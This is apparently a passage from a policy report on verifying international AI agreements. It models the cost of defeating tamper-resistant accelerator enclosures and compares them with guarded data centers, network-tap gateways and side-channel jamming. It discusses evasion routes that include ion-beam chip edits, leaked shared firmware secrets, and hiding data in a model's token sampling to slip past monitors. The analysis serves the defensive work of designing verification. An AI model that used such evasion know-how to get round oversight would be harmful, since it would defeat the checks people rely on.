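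Some accelerators that really have failed can also return to service. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that around a dozen companies in China repair Nvidia accelerators, mostly H100s, that the United States has banned from export there. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* reports that one company charges between $1,400 and $2,800 per repair and has a test room that can hold 256 servers, and that another can handle 200 accelerators a month, which is equivalent to 2,400 a year. Aarne and Petrie therefore want failed devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction.

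The facility also must check that it is destroying the right device. Two men convicted in Washington in 2024 belonged to a group that had sent Apple more than 6,000 fake iPhones with copied serial numbers to get real ones as replacements. An operator could likewise hand in a dead counterfeit and keep the working accelerator. A signature check won't help if the returned device is too damaged to sign anything. The verifier would need a physical record from the factory, such as detailed images of the package, or would have to open the device and confirm it contains the right silicon before crossing it off the list.

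## What it would cost to defeat enclosures across a fleet

There seems to be no public record of anyone breaking into an enclosure built for AI accelerators, so nobody has measured what it costs. The published figures are judgments, design goals and one informal guess. In a simple cost model, how often an attempt ruins the accelerator and whether the devices share a secret both matter more than laboratory time.

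### Published estimates

Petrie and Aarne don't estimate the cost of defeating today's best enclosures, though they think states probably can. They consider an enclosure secure enough if getting around it costs most actors more than they would gain. Ansari similarly says circumvention should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance. He worries more about a backdoor added during design, packaging or fabrication than about states attacking chips one at a time, because one backdoor would spread through a whole production run. That ranking is plausible, but he gives no figures for either kind of attack.

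RAND's 2024 report, as Ansari summarizes it, describes current accelerators' protections as making circumvention gradually more expensive but not fully preventing it. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden their chips, but this covers the defender's work, not the attacker's.

Petrie comes closest to naming an attacker's budget. His chip design, which nobody has built, has thousands of security blocks and is meant to stop a clandestine $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. For 10,000 chips, that is $100,000 each, or two and a half times the $40,000 accelerator price assumed earlier.

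The only published estimate of what it would cost to alter an accelerator chip seems to be a guess on LessWrong by jonathan h of TamperSec, who put it at probably less than $1,000. The guess is based on renting a focused ion beam at $100 to $350 an hour, with less than an hour for the edit and about a day of preparation. It is extrapolated from work on the RP2350, a one-dollar microcontroller that Raspberry Pi used in a contest. In that work, the ion beam only helped to read the memory and did not alter any circuits. The guess also seems to leave out most of the labor. At the $165 an hour that one university charges for its staff, eight hours of preparation would add about $1,300. TamperSec sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if customers believe the attacks are cheap.

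Petrie and jonathan h disagree about whether the edit is possible. Petrie argues that the features of advanced chips are smaller than most common ion beam tools can resolve. According to jonathan h, gallium beams can make edits as small as about 7 nanometers, and helium beams can go down to 1 or 2 nanometers at three to five times the price. The finest wires in the H100's generation are around 30 nanometers apart, center to center, so resolution alone probably doesn't rule out an edit. The total cost also depends heavily on how often the chip would still work afterwards.

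The measured prices come from attacks on other targets. The DDRop attack, for example, used an interposer with $159 in parts, but the server it attacked had no enclosure. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of today's AI chips. If the organizers also offered a prize for opening an enclosure without triggering its tamper response, and recorded how many devices each team ruined, they would replace several of these guesses with data.

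### A cost model

Suppose an operator wants a certain number of accelerators that work without restrictions. The total cost is

F + (N / s) × m + N × ((1 − s) / s) × V,

where

- N is the number of working accelerators the operator wants
- F is the cost of developing the attack, which the operator pays once
- m is the cost of each attempt, including opening the enclosure, altering the device and testing it
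- s is the share of attempts that succeed
- V is the value of an accelerator that a failed attempt ruins.

If four attempts in five succeed, the operator needs 12,500 attempts to get 10,000 working accelerators, and ruins the other 2,500. The table shows two illustrative cases, both with F at $50 million, V at $40,000 and N at 10,000.

| | Harder attack | Easier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt (m) | $5,000 | $500 |
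| Success rate (s) | 80% | 95% |
| Accelerators ruined | 2,500 | 526 |
| Development, per working device | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Attempts, per working device | $6,250 | $526 |
| Ruined accelerators, per working device | $10,000 | $2,105 |
| Total per working device | $21,250 | about $7,630 |
| Total for 10,000 devices | $212.5 million | about $76 million |

A state that has left a treaty and already owns the accelerators would pay about half their purchase price to defeat the enclosures in the harder case and a fifth in the easier one. Neither price would stop a government that badly wants the computing power. With $1 billion, an attacker could unlock about 58,000 accelerators in the harder case and 361,000 in the easier one, so neither enclosure would come close to Petrie's goal.

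Visa's old threshold of $25,000 per payment terminal suggests a more demanding standard. If m were $25,000 in the harder case, each working accelerator would cost the attacker $46,250, which is more than the price of a new one.

### How many devices the operator needs

Development accounts for most of the cost of attacking a few devices, but its share falls to almost nothing as the number of devices grows. The table varies only the number of devices.

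| Working devices wanted | Harder attack, per device | Easier attack, per device |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about $516,000 | about $503,000 |
| 2,048 (the DeepSeek-sized run) | about $40,700 | about $27,000 |
| 10,000 | $21,250 | about $7,630 |
| 100,000 | $16,750 | about $3,130 |
| 1,000,000 | $16,300 | about $2,680 |

In the harder case, an operator that wants 2,048 accelerators would pay about as much per device as it would for a new, unrestricted one, assuming someone would sell it one. For a million devices, nearly all of the cost would come from the individual attempts and the accelerators they ruin.

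The number of devices an operator needs also tends to fall over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how reproducing an AI capability gets cheaper after someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so that more actors find it worth acquiring. If a model that takes 10,000 accelerators today takes 2,500 in a few years, the cost of the harder attack falls from $212.5 million to about $91 million, and inspectors would have a quarter as many tampered devices to find.

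The operator may have to pay for development more than once, because a new generation of accelerators may need a new attack. If each attack cost $50 million to develop and the operator needed a new one every two and a half years, it would spend $200 million on development over a decade. These repeated costs favor the verifier, but they would shrink if manufacturers used the same enclosure for several generations, as they could with standard trays and racks.

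The formula also leaves out delay. If each attempt takes a day, the time jonathan h guesses for preparation, 50 workbenches would need 250 days to make 12,500 attempts. The average accelerator would wait about four months and lose roughly $3,400 in value. A state racing a rival would probably care more about the delay than the money.

### Why destroying the chip raises the price

The tamper response determines whether a failed attempt costs the operator $40,000 or nothing. If the enclosure only erases its keys, an overt operator can try again on the same device, so V is close to zero. The next table compares the two responses for 10,000 devices, with m at $5,000.

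| Success rate | Keys erased, chip survives | Chip destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about $10,300 | about $12,400 |
| 80% | $11,250 | $21,250 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $55,000 |
| 20% | $30,000 | $190,000 |

Destroying an accelerator when an attack on it fails adds little to the cost for an attacker who almost always succeeds. It is very effective against one who fails half the time, because that attacker ruins an average of one accelerator for each one that still works afterward. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) originally required that any bypass permanently disable the device, which in the formula means a success rate of zero and an infinite cost.

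These costs assume that the mechanism reliably destroys the chip when an attempt fails. If it did so in only half of failed attempts, roughly what happened in the BSides tests, the cost of ruined accelerators would fall by half, from $10,000 to $5,000 per working device in the harder case. The price of an accelerator may also be the wrong value for V, because a state under export controls may be unable to replace its losses at any price. If such a state owned 10,000 accelerators and succeeded 80 percent of the time, it would be left with 8,000 working ones.

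The cost also depends on how many accelerators each enclosure holds. Suppose each enclosure surrounds a rack of 72 accelerators, an attempt on a rack costs $50,000, and a failed attempt destroys everything inside. At an 80 percent success rate, an operator would need about 174 attempts to get 10,000 working accelerators and would lose around 35 racks, worth $2.9 million each. Including development, the total would be about $159 million, or $15,900 per working device. That is less than the $21,250 for individual enclosures because each successful attempt opens 72 accelerators, but the destroyed racks still account for most of the total. If the rack enclosures only erased keys, the total would fall to about $59 million, most of it for development.

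Petrie's security blocks would raise the cost by requiring many edits per chip, because he expects that an attacker would have to disable most of them. With 10,000 blocks, ten minutes per edit and jonathan h's guessed rental rates, 5,000 edits would cost between $83,000 and $292,000 per chip. Failed edits would cost even more. At the 99.9 percent success rate per edit assumed earlier, and if one failure ruined the chip, fewer than one chip in 100 would survive all 5,000 edits. The attacker would ruin about 148 accelerators, worth $5.9 million, for every one that worked. An attacker would probably try to steal the keys that sign the licenses instead.

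### Secrets that unlock many devices

If one secret unlocks every device, the operator does the difficult work once and then copies a file. Suppose it costs $50 million to obtain a decrypted copy of the firmware and $10 to load it onto each accelerator, with hardly any failures. Unlocking 10,000 devices would cost $5,010 each, and unlocking a million would cost $60 each. Enclosures that destroy the chip during a break-in wouldn't protect the rest of the fleet, because the operator wouldn't need to open any more of them after getting the secret.

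The $50 million figure may also be far too high. If a $5 million bribe persuaded one of the manufacturer's employees to leak the firmware, defeating the enclosures on 10,000 accelerators would cost $510 per accelerator.

Petrie therefore recommends that any secret stored in a chip be unique to that chip, so that reading one doesn't unlock many. In his main design the valuable secret is the authority's private key, and separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. If a million chips were divided into 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. The authority would have to store the keys separately, since a thief who found all 100 in one place could unlock the whole fleet.

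A firmware flaw has much the same effect as a shared secret. With Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card, for example, an operator would have to repeat the voltage faults on every card but could use the firmware exploit on all of them without a physical attack.

An operator that needs only one device pays little more than the development cost. In the harder case, extracting a single attestation key would cost about $50,016,000, of which $50 million is the development cost, F. One key could be enough to forge a statement about a whole training run, if the verifier accepts one device's signature for it. Defeating one machine's enclosure could also be enough to steal a model's weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* puts each frontier developer's spending at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so $50 million would be cheap for a rival. A fleet-wide cost per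 device therefore doesn't help a verifier that depends on a single key.

### When the operator has to stay hidden

The deterrence rule given at the beginning compared the chance of discovery, p, times the resulting loss, L, with the gain from cheating, G. A covert operator also has to count the cost of the attack, C, so it holds back when

p × L + C > G.

Suppose a hidden run on 2,048 accelerators is worth $1 billion to a company, and discovery would cost it $10 billion. If the attack were free, a 10 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter the company. The harder attack would cost about $83 million for that many devices, which lowers the required chance only to 9.2 percent. The easier attack would cost $55 million and lower it to 9.4 percent.

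An enclosure deters this kind of operator more by preserving evidence of tampering than by being expensive to open. At a site with 20,000 accelerators, inspecting one at random would have a 10 percent chance of picking one of the 2,048 that were tampered with, so the operator is deterred if inspectors can reliably recognize tampering. If the attack leaves no trace, making it $50 million more expensive hardly changes the operator's decision.

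Destroying the chip helps against a covert operator, because dead accelerators are hard to explain. To get 2,048 working devices at an 80 percent success rate, the operator would ruin 512. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a site with 20,000 accelerators has around 350 ordinary failures a year, so the operator would have to spread the losses over several years or explain a suspicious number of failures. At a 95 percent success rate, the operator would ruin only about 108 and could probably hide them among the ordinary failures, unless the verifier collects and examines every failed device.

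The gains and losses of states are harder to express in dollars. Aarne and Petrie use a model of two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If one side cheats, the agreement collapses and both sides race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

W × (1 − c) × w < 1,

where W is the value of winning the race, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w the chance that the side that cheated first wins. With W at 1.5 and c at 10 percent, a state should cheat only if it expects to win at least 74 percent of the time.

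These inputs are assumptions. Aarne and Petrie support the 10 percent with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher without coordination. The value of winning is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it, since raising it from 1.5 to 2 would lower the threshold to 56 percent. In the model, defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit makes cheating look less attractive than it is.

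This model leaves out the price of breaking into accelerators, which probably doesn't matter for a state, since even $212.5 million is small compared with what it hopes to gain. Time matters more, because a state that has to open its accelerators one by one gives its rival months to notice, which keeps the state's chance of winning closer to even. But a firmware flaw could unlock the whole fleet before the rival reacts.

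Enclosures that enforce rules make cheating harder, but they also make successful cheating more valuable. Under an agreement that relies only on verification, a state that discovers cheating can immediately put its own unrestricted accelerators to work. If the hardware also blocks forbidden work, a state that gets around the block has an advantage over a rival whose accelerators remain locked. Aarne and Petrie think this could make states less willing to sign an agreement that includes enforcement.

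### Whether AI makes attacks cheaper

AI could lower the development cost, F, if software can do much of the work it pays for. Suppose $30 million of the $50 million pays 100 specialists for a year, $10 million buys instruments, and $10 million replaces 250 accelerators that the team ruins while practicing. If AI did half of the specialists' work at negligible cost, F would fall to $35 million. For 10,000 devices, the harder attack would then cost $19,750 per device instead of $21,250, and the easier one about $6,130 instead of $7,630. The cost of extracting a single key would fall much further, by almost a third.

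AI can search firmware for flaws, process noisy measurements and trace circuits in microscope images. But someone still has to drill through the wall and handle the chip, and each accelerator ruined in the attempt costs as much as it would without AI. AI will therefore probably help most with attacks that bypass the enclosure. It could also help defenders find flaws before production, but once enclosures ship, recalling their sensor-filled walls is harder than patching software.

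Some hardware attacks are becoming cheaper anyway. An industry panelist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns* said that something that used to cost $5,000 can now be done for $100 or $200. This is a remark, not a measurement, and second-hand equipment and published designs could explain such a drop without AI. In the harder case, a fall in m from $5,000 to $200 would lower the price per working accelerator only from $21,250 to $15,250, because the operator would still lose $10,000 in ruined accelerators for each success. An enclosure that destroys the chip therefore keeps more of its value as tools get cheaper than one that doesn't, as long as the success rate doesn't also rise.

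For a covert operator, needing fewer people may matter more than the money saved. If each team member has a 1 percent chance of exposing the project in a given year, a team of 100 has a 63 percent chance of exposure that year. A team of ten doing the same work with AI would have a chance of just under 10 percent. In the example of the $1 billion hidden run, the larger team's risk of exposure would be enough to deter the company. With the smaller team and the remaining development costs of about $20 million, the expected gains and losses would be nearly equal, without counting the risk from inspections.

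## Guarded facilities as an alternative to trusted enclosures

A verifier that doesn't trust an enclosure could guard the whole building instead, by posting its own people at the doors, installing cameras, and recording the data that enters and leaves the accelerators. The most detailed plan of this kind is MIRI's working draft on low-trust verification, written by Naci Cankaya of the institute's Technical Governance Team and dated June 23, 2026. The draft treats seals and PUFs as one layer of protection among several, and Cankaya invites experts to point out its mistakes.

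### Doubts about sealed devices

Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)", because the verifier never knows everything that adversary can do. The chips inside the enclosure are also a problem. For three decades, arms-control researchers have tried to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The working paper therefore recommends giving low priority to processors and accelerators that two rival states could both trust.

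Flaws in hardware are also expensive to fix. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion. A verifier, by contrast, can change its guards' routine within days. One of the 18 experts interviewed for the paper said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained. That probably includes software attacks, like the one on IBM's 4758, so the remark is weak evidence that the physical enclosures can be breached.

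### Recording traffic and checking samples

In Cankaya's design, the verifier continuously monitors who enters the data center, which devices they touch, and the perimeter outside. Inspectors occasionally check seals and other parts chosen at random. The evidence about what the accelerators compute comes from network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable:

1. A tap sits on the cable that connects a group of accelerators to the outside. It computes a hash of each batch of data and sends only the hash to the verifier.
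2. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of what each batch contained, such as the answer to a customer's question. It can't substitute other data later, because the hash would no longer match.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, at any time it likes.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside the same building.
5. At least three computers check the data and rerun the computation. The operator supplies one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
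6. If the computers agree, they release a very short result, by default just the hashes that passed.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter, essentially two glass fibers fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends out. The operator can recompute the hashes to confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts like this splitter, which contain no circuits that could hide a Trojan.

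The inspection formula applies here to computations instead of devices. If one computation in 1,000 is false, 3,000 perfect checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false computation, however large the data center is. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the operator cheated, because a cosmic ray or a software error could also cause one. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, but doesn't specify the procedure.

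The design is better suited to checking how people use finished models than to detecting hidden training. A group of a few hundred accelerators can serve customers with modest traffic to the outside, which is easy to record. Detecting training requires either monitoring a much larger group or tapping the far faster cables between accelerators, and engineers are still testing whether such taps are practical. An optional addition is to fill all the accelerators' memory with random data and then demand samples of it under a tight deadline. This erases any hidden model, provided the operator has nowhere else to store it. Cankaya estimates this process would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives.

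### The Oxford gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., Oxford, April 2026) describes the recording device in more detail. Its gateway would handle all traffic between a data center and the outside world. Besides computing hashes, it would remove ways for an operator to hide a message, such as in unused packet fields or in the exact time each packet leaves. Where a field has to be random, both sides would contribute a secret number and the gateway would combine them, so that neither side controls the result.

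Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of 100,000 accelerators would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year, which would require about 22.5 million euros' worth of hard drives. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. They expect that compression and better formats could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. A language model chooses each token, or word fragment, partly at random, and a rerun may not reproduce every choice because rounding differs slightly between chips. An operator could use this uncertainty to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the leak could reach 40 million bits per second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

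Exact reruns would close most of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding. The demonstration used a small model, Qwen3 4B, and MIRI's working paper describes the software as a proof of concept that still needs optimizing.

According to the Oxford paper, the whole scheme depends on the gateway being the only way for data to leave the building, which requires "robust physical monitoring that we do not address". The gateway makes the results of secret computation hard to remove from the data center but doesn't prevent the computation itself. As of April nobody had built such a gateway, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration device in a few months.

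### Blocking the other ways out

An operator could bypass the gateway through a side channel, a physical path not intended for communication. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Cankaya, MIRI, May 29, 2026) surveys these paths. Researchers have made ordinary memory chips transmit 100,000 bits per second by radio through 15 cm of concrete. Others have used ultrasound to send 17 million bits per second through 6 cm of steel. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

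The study's approach is to drown these signals in noise. The highest rate at which a channel can carry information is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. To hold a channel with a range of 1 gigahertz down to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. A jammer can supply part of that ratio and metal walls the rest. Because the verifier knows what noise its own jammer produces, it can subtract the noise and still listen for the operator's signal.

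Cankaya's example puts a sheet-metal enclosure around every eight racks, with jammers and antennas inside and filters on the power cables. Cooling water falls through open air in a transparent tank, which interrupts sound traveling through the pipes. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills from below. These enclosures are far simpler than the ones in a flexHEG because they only have to weaken signals, while guards and inspectors deal with intruders.

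The study accepts leaks of single-digit kilobits per second rather than trying to stop every leak, on the grounds that leaking a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. That argument is strongest for a single channel. If the limit applies to each group of eight racks, a site with 1,000 racks has 125 groups and could leak 625 kilobits per second in total. The operator could then extract the same model in about ten days, assuming they could also get all those signals out of the building.

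Leaked text is a bigger worry than leaked models. A channel of 5 kilobits per second carries 54 megabytes a day, or roughly nine million English words. An operator could use it to collect the results of secret research or instructions for a cyberattack. Tolerating such a channel therefore suits a treaty that limits training and model theft better than one that restricts what people use models for. Violations of use restrictions are the hardest kind to detect, according to MIRI's working paper.

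Materials would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. For 1,000 racks, that is $4.4 million to $19 million. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could easily cost more. For example, taking apart and destroying ten $4 million racks to look for hidden transmitters would cost $40 million.

This analysis comes from a three-week research sprint. Cankaya expects the defenses to work against a covert operator in a guarded building, but nobody has built or attacked the setup. The price of the power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers now make them mostly by hand.

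### Comparing guards with enclosures

The table compares a guarded building with two kinds of enclosure, using the development times given earlier for flexHEGs.

| | Guarded building | Tamper-evident enclosure | Self-disabling enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to retrofit | Weeks or months, as a goal | 2 to 4 years | No published estimate |
| Foreign presence on site | Guards or monitored cameras all the time, plus inspections | Inspections | Inspections, at least at first |
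| When the verifier needs the operator's consent | Every day | At every inspection | For inspections, but not to keep the rules in force |
| If the operator expels the inspectors | Accelerators keep running without restrictions | Accelerators keep running without restrictions | Restrictions remain until the operator breaks in |

Guards are clearly faster to deploy than enclosures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data center entrances as highly feasible in less than two years, and says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access. The goal of deploying the full system in weeks or months is much less certain, because Cankaya set it as a design requirement, not as a schedule based on experience.

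The cost of guarding depends mostly on the number of buildings. Suppose a site needs ten guard posts, each post takes five people to staff around the clock, and each person costs $150,000 a year. Guarding the site then costs $7.5 million a year. That is about 0.2 percent of the hardware's value for a site with 100,000 accelerators worth $4 billion, but about 19 percent for a site with 1,000 accelerators. Enclosures cost roughly the same per accelerator at a site of any size, so they make more sense for small sites.

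Staffing may be as hard as funding. Ansari regards inspections as ready now but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring. AMC Insights (2026) points out that the international chemical weapons inspectorate loses experienced people because it limits their employment to seven years. Its inspection methods have stayed useful since 1997 because chemical weapons have changed little. But AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would have to revise their methods continually.

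Guards are also more intrusive than enclosures, because they are foreigners in a building full of trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Cankaya's system reduces this problem by giving the verifier only hashes and short results. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that computing on private data without revealing it improves on having inspectors examine weapons in person. Even so, the operator would have to accept foreign jammers, antennas and cameras next to its most valuable machines. An enclosure would require fewer foreigners on site, but the operator would have to worry about a foreign device that can shut down its accelerators.

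### When the inspectors have to leave

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon almost four years later. A state that expelled the guards from a data center could misuse the accelerators much sooner, because they already work and the state would only have to remove the verifier's equipment and reconnect some cables.

The verifier would at least know at once if the operator refused to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat such a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear agreements do. This is valuable against an operator that wants to hide a violation, but it doesn't restrain one that is willing to violate the treaty openly.

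Advocates of enclosures therefore reply that only hardware that can disable itself still constrains an operator that defects openly. Aarne and Petrie argue that when devices enforce rules that several states have agreed to, no single state can suddenly abandon the agreement. A state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making unrestricted accelerators, but the others would have time to react.

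The cost model in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how long enclosures would delay an operator. With 50 workbenches, one attempt a day at each and an 80 percent success rate, an operator would free 40 accelerators a day. Even if it had developed the attack in advance, it would need about seven weeks to free the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. If the accelerators were in a guarded building instead, the operator could use all of them almost immediately. An operator with a firmware flaw that works on every device would avoid the seven-week delay.

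Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, add that there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring that isn't built into the hardware. Their argument is mainly about software, and Cankaya would answer it with guards and inspectors for as long as the operator lets them in. Once the operator refuses them entry, the advocates' reply is correct in principle, but it relies on an enclosure that doesn't exist yet. In the only public tests of destroying an accelerator, half of the attempts succeeded.

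Self-disabling hardware has another advantage over guards, who can only watch the sites they know about. Cankaya's working paper excludes undeclared data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work as one way to address them, because the restriction stays with the server wherever the operator takes it.

### Using both

Guards posted by the verifier would make it much easier for an enclosure to protect an accelerator. An operator can't carry a focused ion beam system past the guards or take an accelerator to a laboratory unnoticed. If guards can reach any rack within five minutes, the enclosure only has to raise an alarm and resist tampering for that long.

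The verifier could also put its best enclosures around the taps and gateways instead of the accelerators. These devices are small and give off far less heat, so the meshes that protect bank modules might work with few changes. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident enclosures for such monitoring devices and routine inspections of a random sample. A break-in would then threaten the evidence about the accelerators, but it would give no one a reason to destroy a $40,000 chip.

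Staff can provide evidence that neither guards nor enclosures can. Large AI projects can involve many people, and OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programs and interviews would also expose attempts to defeat the hardware, since those attempts need people too. This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work, and a state can also weaken it by choosing loyal employees and keeping them under surveillance.

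Expiring licenses could still offer protection if the operator expels everyone, because the verifier would stop issuing them and the operator would have to break into the accelerators one by one. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which the operator's own chips issue the licenses while the verifier watches. The operator then has no foreign kill switch to fear, but it can keep issuing itself licenses after an expulsion, so the protection is lost.

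States could also use the two approaches in sequence. *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a scheme that combines simple verification hardware in existing data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked, where they can analyze evidence without revealing secrets. States could start with this scheme and guards, then require self-disabling enclosures on later generations of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the older accelerators would remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the first enclosed generation came out. Until the end of that period, a state that expelled the inspectors would still have a large stock of unrestricted hardware.
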